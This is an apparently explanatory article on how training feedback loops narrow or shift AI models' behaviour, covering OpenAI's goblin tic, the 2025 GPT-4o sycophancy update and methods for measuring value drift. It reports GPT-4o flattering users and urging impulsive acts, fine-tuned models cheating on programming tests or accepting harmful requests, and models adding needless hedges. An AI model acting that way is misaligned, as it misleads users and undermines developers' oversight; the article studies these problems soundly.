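Qiu and colleagues study beliefs about facts. Suppose 100 people and a chatbot are estimating what share of the public prefers coffee. Each person keeps asking acquaintances and also consults the chatbot. The chatbot's estimate is based partly on that person's own earlier answers, so a person who treats it as independent evidence counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. The chatbot then learns from this confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

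The mathematics tracks each belief's precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. The $N$ agents are one AI system and $N-1$ people. Two fractions measure trust. The AI system counts a fraction $\lambda_1$ of the precision each person reports, and each person counts a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the precision the AI system reports.

If every person holds one unit of precision, the AI system takes in $(N-1)\lambda_1$ units from them, and each person then gets back $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The critical point is where exactly one unit returns:

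$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\,\lambda_2 = 1$$

Below this threshold, recycled evidence fades, new observations dominate, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. Above it, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so everyone becomes certain of an early estimate and later facts hardly change it. With 100 people and one AI system, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. In numerical tests, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

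A false value can still be very close to the truth. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the final error is typically about 2 percent of the error in a single observation, because the group pools thousands of observations before its belief settles. The theorem shows that the group stops learning, which does the most harm if everyone's early evidence was biased in the same way or if the facts change later.

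The threshold is also harder to reach in a large population than the formula suggests. People trust each member of a large crowd less than a friend, so $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ may fall as $N$ grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions also make lock-in less likely, while flattery could make it more likely. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which AI systems that flattered users or agreed with them too readily gained more of their trust.

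### One hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in natural language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert authority. In each round, the authority summarised all 100 opinions in a single statement, and the simulated people then revised their views in response.

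Opinions became less diverse on all four topics. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two opposing camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9. Opinions on the other topics also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held in eight runs.

Double counting alone doesn't explain why opinions went to an extreme, because an authority that only averaged two equal camps would have drawn everyone to the middle. GPT-4.1-Nano played every role, so its own leanings may have determined which extreme they moved toward. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that could have contradicted it. The simulation shows that such a system can converge, but real people know more and differ more from one another.

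### What changed in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations also used in the research on fine-tuning. They analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation, then arranged these in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages are far apart on the tree. It covers only concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

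The first question was whether diversity fell over time. On the main measure, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. With all concepts included, it fell in both groups. Across six ways of measuring diversity, the GPT-3.5 trend was clearly upward on three and clearly downward on two.

They then looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. This method assumes that most other influences, such as growing interest in an election, change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. The five other measures largely agreed for two of the switches. For the remaining one, the last GPT-3.5 update, only one of the five showed a clear downward turn, and one pointed upward.

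A third analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for the date, the language and each user's habits. Estimated diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance ($p = 0.07$).

A break at an update could have a cause other than a feedback loop. A new version may be better at programming or refuse more political questions, and users would then ask it for different things even if its developers had never trained it on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues assume each update had learned from newer human data, but WildChat doesn't show how OpenAI trained the models. Users may also have moved some tasks from one model to the other, and four months of GPT-4 data are missing.

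The measure also captures what people ask about, which is not the same as what they believe. Someone who asks twenty questions about abortion law contributes little variety, whatever their opinion. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest investigating the cause with randomised experiments, for example by using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

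### Judgments that change without AI

People's answers also vary when no AI is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the decision was hard.

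Researchers who compared people's preferences before and after chatbot use could easily mistake such changes for the chatbot's influence. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning people to the assistants and including a control group.

Random inconsistency in people's answers would slow the drift in a training loop. If everyone gave the opposite of their usual answer 20 percent of the time, a 60–40 majority for coffee would look like 56–44, and selection would favour coffee less strongly.

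But some of the changes followed a pattern. The participants who answered most consistently based their choices on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered most to them. Either way, repeated judging alone can narrow the criteria people use, and paid raters judge far more pairs than these participants did.

The inconsistency also made people harder to predict. Models that Keswani and colleagues trained on the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors usually increased as participants made more choices after the model was trained. A developer who retrained the model on their latest answers would fit it to both real changes of mind and lapses of attention, and the choices alone don't show which is which.

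### When AI use brings in new ideas

Influence can also widen what people think about, as the rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 users suggests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may discover more uses for a chatbot as they get to know it. Among occasional users, those who had more conversations raised more varied concepts, while among heavy users the relationship was reversed. The pattern for occasional users could also arise because people who found the chatbot repetitive stopped using it.

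In the essay experiment, light users, who mostly asked the model for information or criticism, cited expert opinion, which people without AI rarely did. Their essays were still about as varied as the control group's. This is a small piece of evidence that using a chatbot as a reference work may add ideas that letting it write the essay would not.

Variety can increase for each person while decreasing across the group. Suppose five friends each drink only their favourite drink, and each has a different favourite. If a chatbot persuades them all to alternate between coffee and tea, each person goes from one drink to two, but the group goes from five to two. The co-evolution paper cites Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of creative work, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their combined output less diverse.

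## Has this happened in deployed models?

Companies rarely explain why a model's behaviour changed, but OpenAI has explained two cases in detail. One is a verbal habit that grew over several versions of its models, and the other is a single update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both cases show parts of the recursive training loop operating in a widely used product, but neither shows a model's values drifting over generations.

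### Goblins in ChatGPT

From late 2025, ChatGPT's metaphors increasingly featured goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published the underlying rates, but if 1 in 10,000 answers mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175 percent rise would bring that to fewer than 3 in 10,000.

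The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The part of the Nerdy instructions that OpenAI has published calls for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but does not mention creatures.

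The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers containing either word higher.

This comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. If it favoured playful answers, the word "goblin" would have spread as emojis do when they occur more often in popular coffee suggestions. Either way, training made the words more common although nobody had asked for them.

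### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, though from a much lower level without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been stronger evidence, but OpenAI does not report one.

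The case prompted a controlled experiment on this kind of transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin". They trained each copy under a single instruction, such as a persona to adopt, then tested it under others. The habit spread widely when the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant". With some other training instructions, it mostly appeared only under the instruction used in training.

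They repeated this with 15 instructions and three other behaviours, including flattery and cheating on programming tests, fine-tuning 120 models in all. Before training, they measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its normal state. The further an instruction moved the activity, the more the habit stayed confined to that instruction, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

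Earlier training made habits spread more easily to other instructions. Without it, the goblin rate was on average 63.5 percentage points higher under the training instruction than under other instructions. When the model had already learned the goblin habit with no special instruction, the gap was only 4.8 points. Part of that drop is expected, because the first stage had taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the gap also shrank, by a smaller amount, when the first stage taught a different behaviour. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit rewarded in one personality may be harder to confine to that personality than it would be in a freshly trained model.

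The experiment shows that such transfer is possible, but gives little idea of how much occurred in ChatGPT. The models tested were small, they learned by imitation instead of reward, and every training answer contained a goblin.

### From one version to the next

OpenAI describes the tic's spread as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model produce the tic even more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

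OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These two steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

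As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to GPT-5.5's instructions in Codex that forbids any talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the line, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people noticed it before OpenAI had explained it.

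This kind of instruction can hide a trained habit without removing it. In another test, Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then instructed it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2 percent of them, while the original model accepted none.

The goblin case includes every step of the feedback loop. A reward led a model to favour a word, answers containing that word entered a later model's training data, and the later model favoured it more strongly. This is preference drift in the broad sense, although the preference was for a word rather than an opinion.

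It is unclear how much the reused answers contributed. OpenAI does not say how many fine-tuning examples contained creature words or what share of the data they made up. Because GPT-5.5's training began before the discovery, OpenAI may also have trained it with the same faulty reward, which could have made it mention goblins even without reused answers. Training a copy of GPT-5.5 with the same rewards but no creature words in its fine-tuning data would separate the two causes, but OpenAI has not reported such a test. The filter also matters for later models, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both wrote training data for GPT-6 Astra.

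### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

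OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

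Under the formula for the best policy in RLHF, a modest change in reward weights can have a large effect. Suppose a user plans to drink ten cups of coffee a day, and the model is equally likely at first to give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main reward is 0.3 higher for the candid reply, while the reward from thumbs data is 0.5 higher for the flattering reply. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only the main reward, the best policy gives the candid reply 95 percent of the time. The candid share falls to 65 percent if the thumbs data gets 30 percent of the total weight, and to 27 percent if the two rewards are weighted equally.

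These numbers are invented, but research supports the assumption that people reward agreement. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings. It also describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted and preferred validating assistants, but became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict after using them.

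Many users liked GPT-4o's answers, at least at first. The case therefore differs from reward-model exploitation, in which a model finds answers that score well but that people dislike.

OpenAI has not shown how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

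### What the tests missed

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though most of their concern was about tone and style.

OpenAI had also given the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of other users. Such comparisons draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model trained to earn approval can be expected to do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the update was good for users. OpenAI gave the result more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

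Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and use feedback in a way that favours long-term satisfaction.

This was a single update, not drift over generations of models. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company does reuse models' answers for fine-tuning, but nothing it has published indicates that the flattering answers were used to train a later model. The case shows that training on people's approval can quickly change a deployed model in a way its developer doesn't want.

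### A later case from Anthropic

In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave a similar explanation for a decline in the prose of Claude models, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差*, 2026). He said that the models after Opus 4.6 had trained more on mathematics and programming, and had also learned to write technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured text that AI models understand well. These models can hold far more in working memory than people can, so the resulting style was too dense for human readers. Kernion said that Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance but does not surpass Opus 4.6.

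Independent research supports the description of the prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the drink the model suggested". The effect was smaller in essays and varied between models. The Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) reports that Clark and colleagues also think training for mathematics, code and reasoning is responsible, but measurements of finished text cannot establish that.

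The Claude case resembles the loops in which models replace human judges. The style lasted for several versions, and Kernion attributes it to the rewards. Similar rewards in each training run would have produced the style repeatedly, even if no version inherited it from its predecessor's answers.

### What outsiders cannot see

*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the difference between Claude's overall word use and that of human writers fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did. GPT models have been moving further from human word choice.

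Such counts reveal a change but not its cause. Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts in the reference data mentions a goblin, and 3 in 1,000 answers by the new model do. If half of the training data was synthetic ($s = 0.5$), a goblin rate of 5 in 1,000 in the synthetic part would explain the increase. If only a tenth was synthetic, that rate would have to be 21 in 1,000. A reward could also produce the same increase without any synthetic data. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know the synthetic share, what the rewards favoured, which models wrote the synthetic data and how the developer filtered it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the synthetic share.

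When DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash produced odd phrasing, some users blamed distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Wu and colleagues call this explanation speculative and note that user reports cannot isolate causes in training. The WildChat study of chatbot users could not isolate them either.

Outsiders may not know which model they are testing. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeated itself less, but kept the same name in its programming interface. Xiaomi announced the change, but without an announcement, testers can mistake a difference between two models for a change in one. The surrounding software can also affect behaviour. Even with full access to the system, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm that a bug had caused one problem in its coding tool Claude Code.

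The goblin mentions were unusually easy to notice. A single one looks odd in an answer about tax, and a text search can count them all across millions of answers. Still, about four months passed between the first check and the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality, and by then another affected model was already in training.

A shift in a model's values can't be detected from a single answer. If a model begins to suggest coffee 75 percent of the time instead of 60, each suggestion still looks normal. To detect the shift, someone has to think of asking about drinks, ask many times, and compare the results with those of an earlier version, which the developer may have withdrawn. For opinions, someone must also judge which side each answer takes.

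Habits of argument are harder to count than words. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add reservations to claims that need none. Counting phrases such as "a weaker version" would not show whether this is true, because some claims deserve a reservation. Horn suggests several possible causes, including an attempt by developers to avoid sycophancy, but has no way to test them.

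People also complain about changes that annoy them, but a change in values may please them. Many users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and a model that moves towards its users' opinions could be even more popular. If people's own tastes shift along with the model, they have even less reason to object. The lack of a documented case of values drifting over model generations is therefore weak evidence that it has not happened.

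## How can drift and narrowing be measured?

Testers look for a shift in a model's values by asking each version the same questions, sorting the answers by what they recommend, and comparing how often the version makes each recommendation with how often earlier versions and people make it.

Suppose 60 percent of the public prefers coffee and 40 percent prefers tea. A model that suggests coffee 60 percent of the time matches the public, one that suggests it 90 percent of the time has narrowed, and one that suggests it 40 percent of the time has drifted. Some common measures detect only one of these changes.

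### Measures of variety

If $p(y)$ is the share of answers that recommend $y$, the entropy $H$ and the effective number of answers $N$ are

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad N = e^{H}$$

The effective number $N$ is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. The 60 percent model has an entropy of 0.67 and an effective number of 1.96, while the 90 percent model has an entropy of 0.33 and an effective number of 1.38. The 40 percent model has the same values as the 60 percent model, because entropy depends on how common the answers are and not on which answer is more common. $N$ also falls when answers narrow without changing their average. For example, if a model's opinions go from 30 percent left-wing, 40 percent centrist and 30 percent right-wing to all centrist, $N$ falls from 2.97 to 1.

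Where people select the training data, the variance of the weight $e^{r}$ indicates how much selection can still change:

$$\mathrm{Var}_p[e^{r}] = \sum_y p(y)\left(e^{r(y)} - \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]\right)^2$$

With a weight of 1.5 for coffee and 1 for tea, the variance is 0.06 for the 60 and 40 percent models and 0.02 for the 90 percent model. The variance doesn't measure narrowing among answers that people like equally. If coffee and cocoa have the same weight, a model can replace all its cocoa suggestions with coffee without changing the variance. The average weight is no substitute, because it is highest for the narrowed model (1.45, compared with 1.30 for the model that matches the public).

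Real answers rarely fall into two neat groups, so researchers often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarities between $n$ answers, where 1 means identical. With $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ as the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

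If all coffee answers are identical and have zero similarity to the tea answers, the nonzero eigenvalues are the two shares, and the score equals $N$. But an embedding model may give "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea" a similarity of 0.8. The 60 percent model's eigenvalues are then 0.90 and 0.10, and its score is 1.37. The 90 percent model scores 1.16, so the same narrowing looks much smaller.

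Many studies, including *Artificial Hivemind*, use the average similarity of all pairs instead. This measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows. As the number of equally common, unrelated ideas rises from two to four to eight, the average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated data but only about half as well on Wikipedia sentences. They recommend against it and suggest Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarises the network's structure. Their second choice is the Vendi score.

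The results also depend on the choice of embedding. When Su and colleagues used an embedding designed to capture style, the measures could not detect variety in meaning. Before using an embedding, a tester can check whether it places a coffee answer closer to a reworded coffee answer than to a tea answer.

### Measures of distance from people

To detect drift, a measure has to compare the model's shares $p(y)$ with a reference, such as the shares $h(y)$ in a human population. The simplest is the total variation distance:

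$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - h(y)|$$

The total variation distance is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the model to match people. It is 0 for the 60 percent model, 0.30 for the 90 percent model and 0.20 for the 40 percent model. The KL divergences for the same three models are 0, 0.23 and 0.08.

Testers should choose a distance measure before they see the results, because different measures can lead to different conclusions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) studied models' answers to a values survey and found only a weak correlation between two common measures, KL divergence and mean-squared distance.

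The preference matching divergence of Xiao and colleagues uses the reward model as its reference. For each prompt $x$, the tester generates two answers and calculates how the policy and the reward model would each split a choice between them:

$$\mathrm{PMD} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{policy}}(\cdot \mid y_1, y_2, x)\,\|\,p_{\text{reward}}(\cdot \mid y_1, y_2, x)\big)\right]$$

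If the reward model has the public's 60–40 preference, the results equal the KL divergences above. If it has moved to 90–10, the narrowed policy gets a perfect score of 0, while the policy that matches the public gets 0.31.

| Measure | 60% coffee | 90% coffee | 40% coffee | What it detects here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers | 1.96 | 1.38 | 1.96 | Narrowing |
| Variance of $e^{r}$ | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Narrowing |
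| Vendi score, similarity 0.8 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.37 | Narrowing |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Both, without telling them apart |
| Preference matching divergence | 0 | 0.23 | 0.08 | Both, if the reward model is right |

A real model can also match its reward model better while unexpectedly becoming less varied. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, standard RLHF gave a divergence from the reward model of 2.23 and an entropy of 1.05. Their modified training lowered the divergence to 1.57 and the entropy to 0.79.

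It is therefore sensible to report at least the effective number of answers and the signed change in each answer's share, which Bhatia and colleagues call drift magnitude. Coffee's share is 30 points higher in the narrowed model than in the 60 percent model, and 20 points lower in the drifted model.

### A test across versions

The test should vary only the model. The prompts should be open-ended and ask for a judgment, not a fact. Bhatia and colleagues built such a set by taking questions written by people from 75 countries, removing the purely factual ones and drawing 50 on each topic. Sampling settings also need to stay the same, because a model that chooses coffee over one alternative 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it 79 percent of the time at 0.3.

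Testers should collect each answer in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds and found that the range of meanings stayed narrow even without retraining. Testers who sample from one long conversation could mistake this effect for a change caused by training.

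Testers also need to record which model answered. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when a provider changes or replaces the model behind a name, nothing in an old audit result shows that the result is out of date. Testers should save every answer, too. The audit in *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of open models but had kept only totals, so it couldn't compare them item by item. It did compare the changes it found with those expected from sampling noise alone. Testing one version twice is a simple way to estimate that noise.

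The World Values Survey is a good template for the human reference. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey repeats most questions between waves, reuses earlier translations and has more than 1,000 respondents per country. Because people's preferences may shift along with the models, testers should compare each model version with both the first survey and the latest. If coffee's share rises from 60 to 75 percent in the model's answers and from 60 to 72 percent among people, the model is only 3 points above the latest survey but 15 above the first.

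### How many answers are enough

Suppose the old version suggests coffee with probability $p_1$ and the new one with probability $p_2$. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, the standard formula for the number of independent answers per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a change from 60 to 55 percent takes $7.84 \times 0.4875 / 0.0025$, or about 1,500, answers per version. A change from 60 to 90 percent takes about 30, and a change from 60 to 59 percent takes about 38,000.

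Surveying people costs more than collecting model answers. If the tester collects enough model answers to measure almost exactly how often the model chooses a given option, about 750 people are enough to detect a five-point gap between the model and the public. Detecting a five-point change in public opinion between two surveys takes about 1,500 people in each.

The formula assumes independent answers. Fifteen hundred answers to one prompt give a precise result for that prompt but say little about the topic. If a tester collects $m$ answers to each of many prompts, and answers to the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

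$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 prompts, five answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 250 answers give about as much information as 83 independent ones. Using the same prompts for both versions of the model recovers some of the lost information, because differences between prompts partly cancel.

Measuring variety requires many answers per prompt. If the 60–40 model answers only five times, all five answers agree in 9 percent of samples, and the measured entropy averages 0.56 instead of the true 0.67. Versions are therefore comparable only if they give the same number of answers per prompt.

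The Vendi score also needs an error margin. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a score of 12.0 for 73 websites, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0. It avoids the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with repeats, because the duplicates make a collection look less varied than it is.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. With 11 unrelated topics and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43 percent. Continuous monitoring is worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard test after every new observation on data in which nothing had changed, and the test raised an alarm in 75 percent of the runs. Li's alternative uses a statistic that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, however often someone checks it.

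### When the judge changes

Testers usually have another language model classify the answers, and switching to a new version of that judge can make an unchanged model appear to drift. If a model chooses coffee over tea 60 percent of the time and the new judge mislabels one in ten of those coffee answers as tea, the measured rate falls to 54 percent.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured drift by having different judge models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them more leniently than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one.

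If all of a judge's scores have shifted together, testers can recalibrate them. If the ranking of the answers has changed, testers have to score the old answers again. If the judge no longer distinguishes between answers, they should not use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial judgments are enough to tell which of these has happened.

Li uses a fixed set of human-labelled answers to separate the judge's drift from the model's. The current judge rescores these answers repeatedly, and since the answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. In 60 test runs with a real version change, the method identified the judge as the cause every time.

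Keeping the old judge avoids this problem, but it may still score answers incorrectly when a new model writes in a different style. The fixed set can't be used to detect these errors because it contains only old answers, so people should also label a sample of each new version's answers.

### Prompts that models have seen

A fixed set of test prompts becomes less reliable once it enters the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known personality and values questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. In a recursive training loop, earlier models' answers to the test may also become training examples for later ones.

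When the training data is public, testers can search it for the test prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for runs of 13 tokens that appeared in both their 15 test sets and the fine-tuning data of the open model Olmo 3. Nine sets overlapped by at most 2 percent, and the other six by 7 to 30 percent. For closed models, testers can keep some prompts private and reword others. If a change appears only with the published wording, the model has probably learned the published prompts.

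### Variety that is only wording

Measures of variety in wording can rise while measures of variety in meaning fall. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write 16 answers to each prompt. On story prompts, the base model scored 0.23 for variety of wording and 0.54 for variety of meaning. The version trained to reason before answering scored 0.80 for wording and 0.20 for meaning. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold while the range of meanings shrank.

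Comparisons with people have the same problem. *SlopBench* (2026) compared the vocabulary of models and human writers in 72 combinations of model and type of text, and the model's vocabulary was richer in every one. Yet some models with varied vocabularies kept opening their texts in the same way.

Answers may also vary less in meaning because fewer of them are wrong. For tasks with a right answer, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among the correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83 percent of the loss in variety remained, so most of it was genuine narrowing. On a set of programming problems, only 38 percent remained.

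### Human panels that use AI

A human reference is useful only if people wrote the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10 percent of responses on the recruitment platform Prolific and in over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates because they could not confirm who had used AI.

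AI answers in the panel make a drifting model look closer to people than it is. For example, if people prefer coffee 60 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the panel's answers come from a model that suggests it 90 percent of the time, the panel will show a 69 percent preference for coffee. The model will then seem to be 21 percentage points away from the public instead of 30.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and telling participants explicitly whether they may use AI. They found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality.

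### Multiple-choice surveys and free answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model's choices may not match what it writes for users. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes food without asking. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions and, separately, from the order of its arguments in longer answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly.

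Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because the order of arguments is an imperfect sign of what a model favours. Values inferred from long answers with five arguments also differed from those inferred from answers with ten or twenty. Still, other research has found similar gaps. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a case in which Mixtral-8×7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 when it had to choose how to act in a described situation.

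Libovický found that multiple-choice survey results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and on whether the tester samples answers or takes the most probable one. A survey can still serve as an early warning if these settings stay fixed, but testers should confirm any change with open-ended questions.

### Tracing a change to the loop

A confirmed change could come from recycled answers, new rewards, new human data or a different training method. Looking for sudden changes at model release dates, as Qiu and colleagues did with users' messages, can't separate these causes.

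The strongest test is to train the new version twice, once with the recycled answers and once with replacements, and keep everything else the same. The replacements can be human answers to the same prompts, or answers from a model that predates the loop. Replacing the recycled answers is better than deleting them, because deletion would also leave the model with less data.

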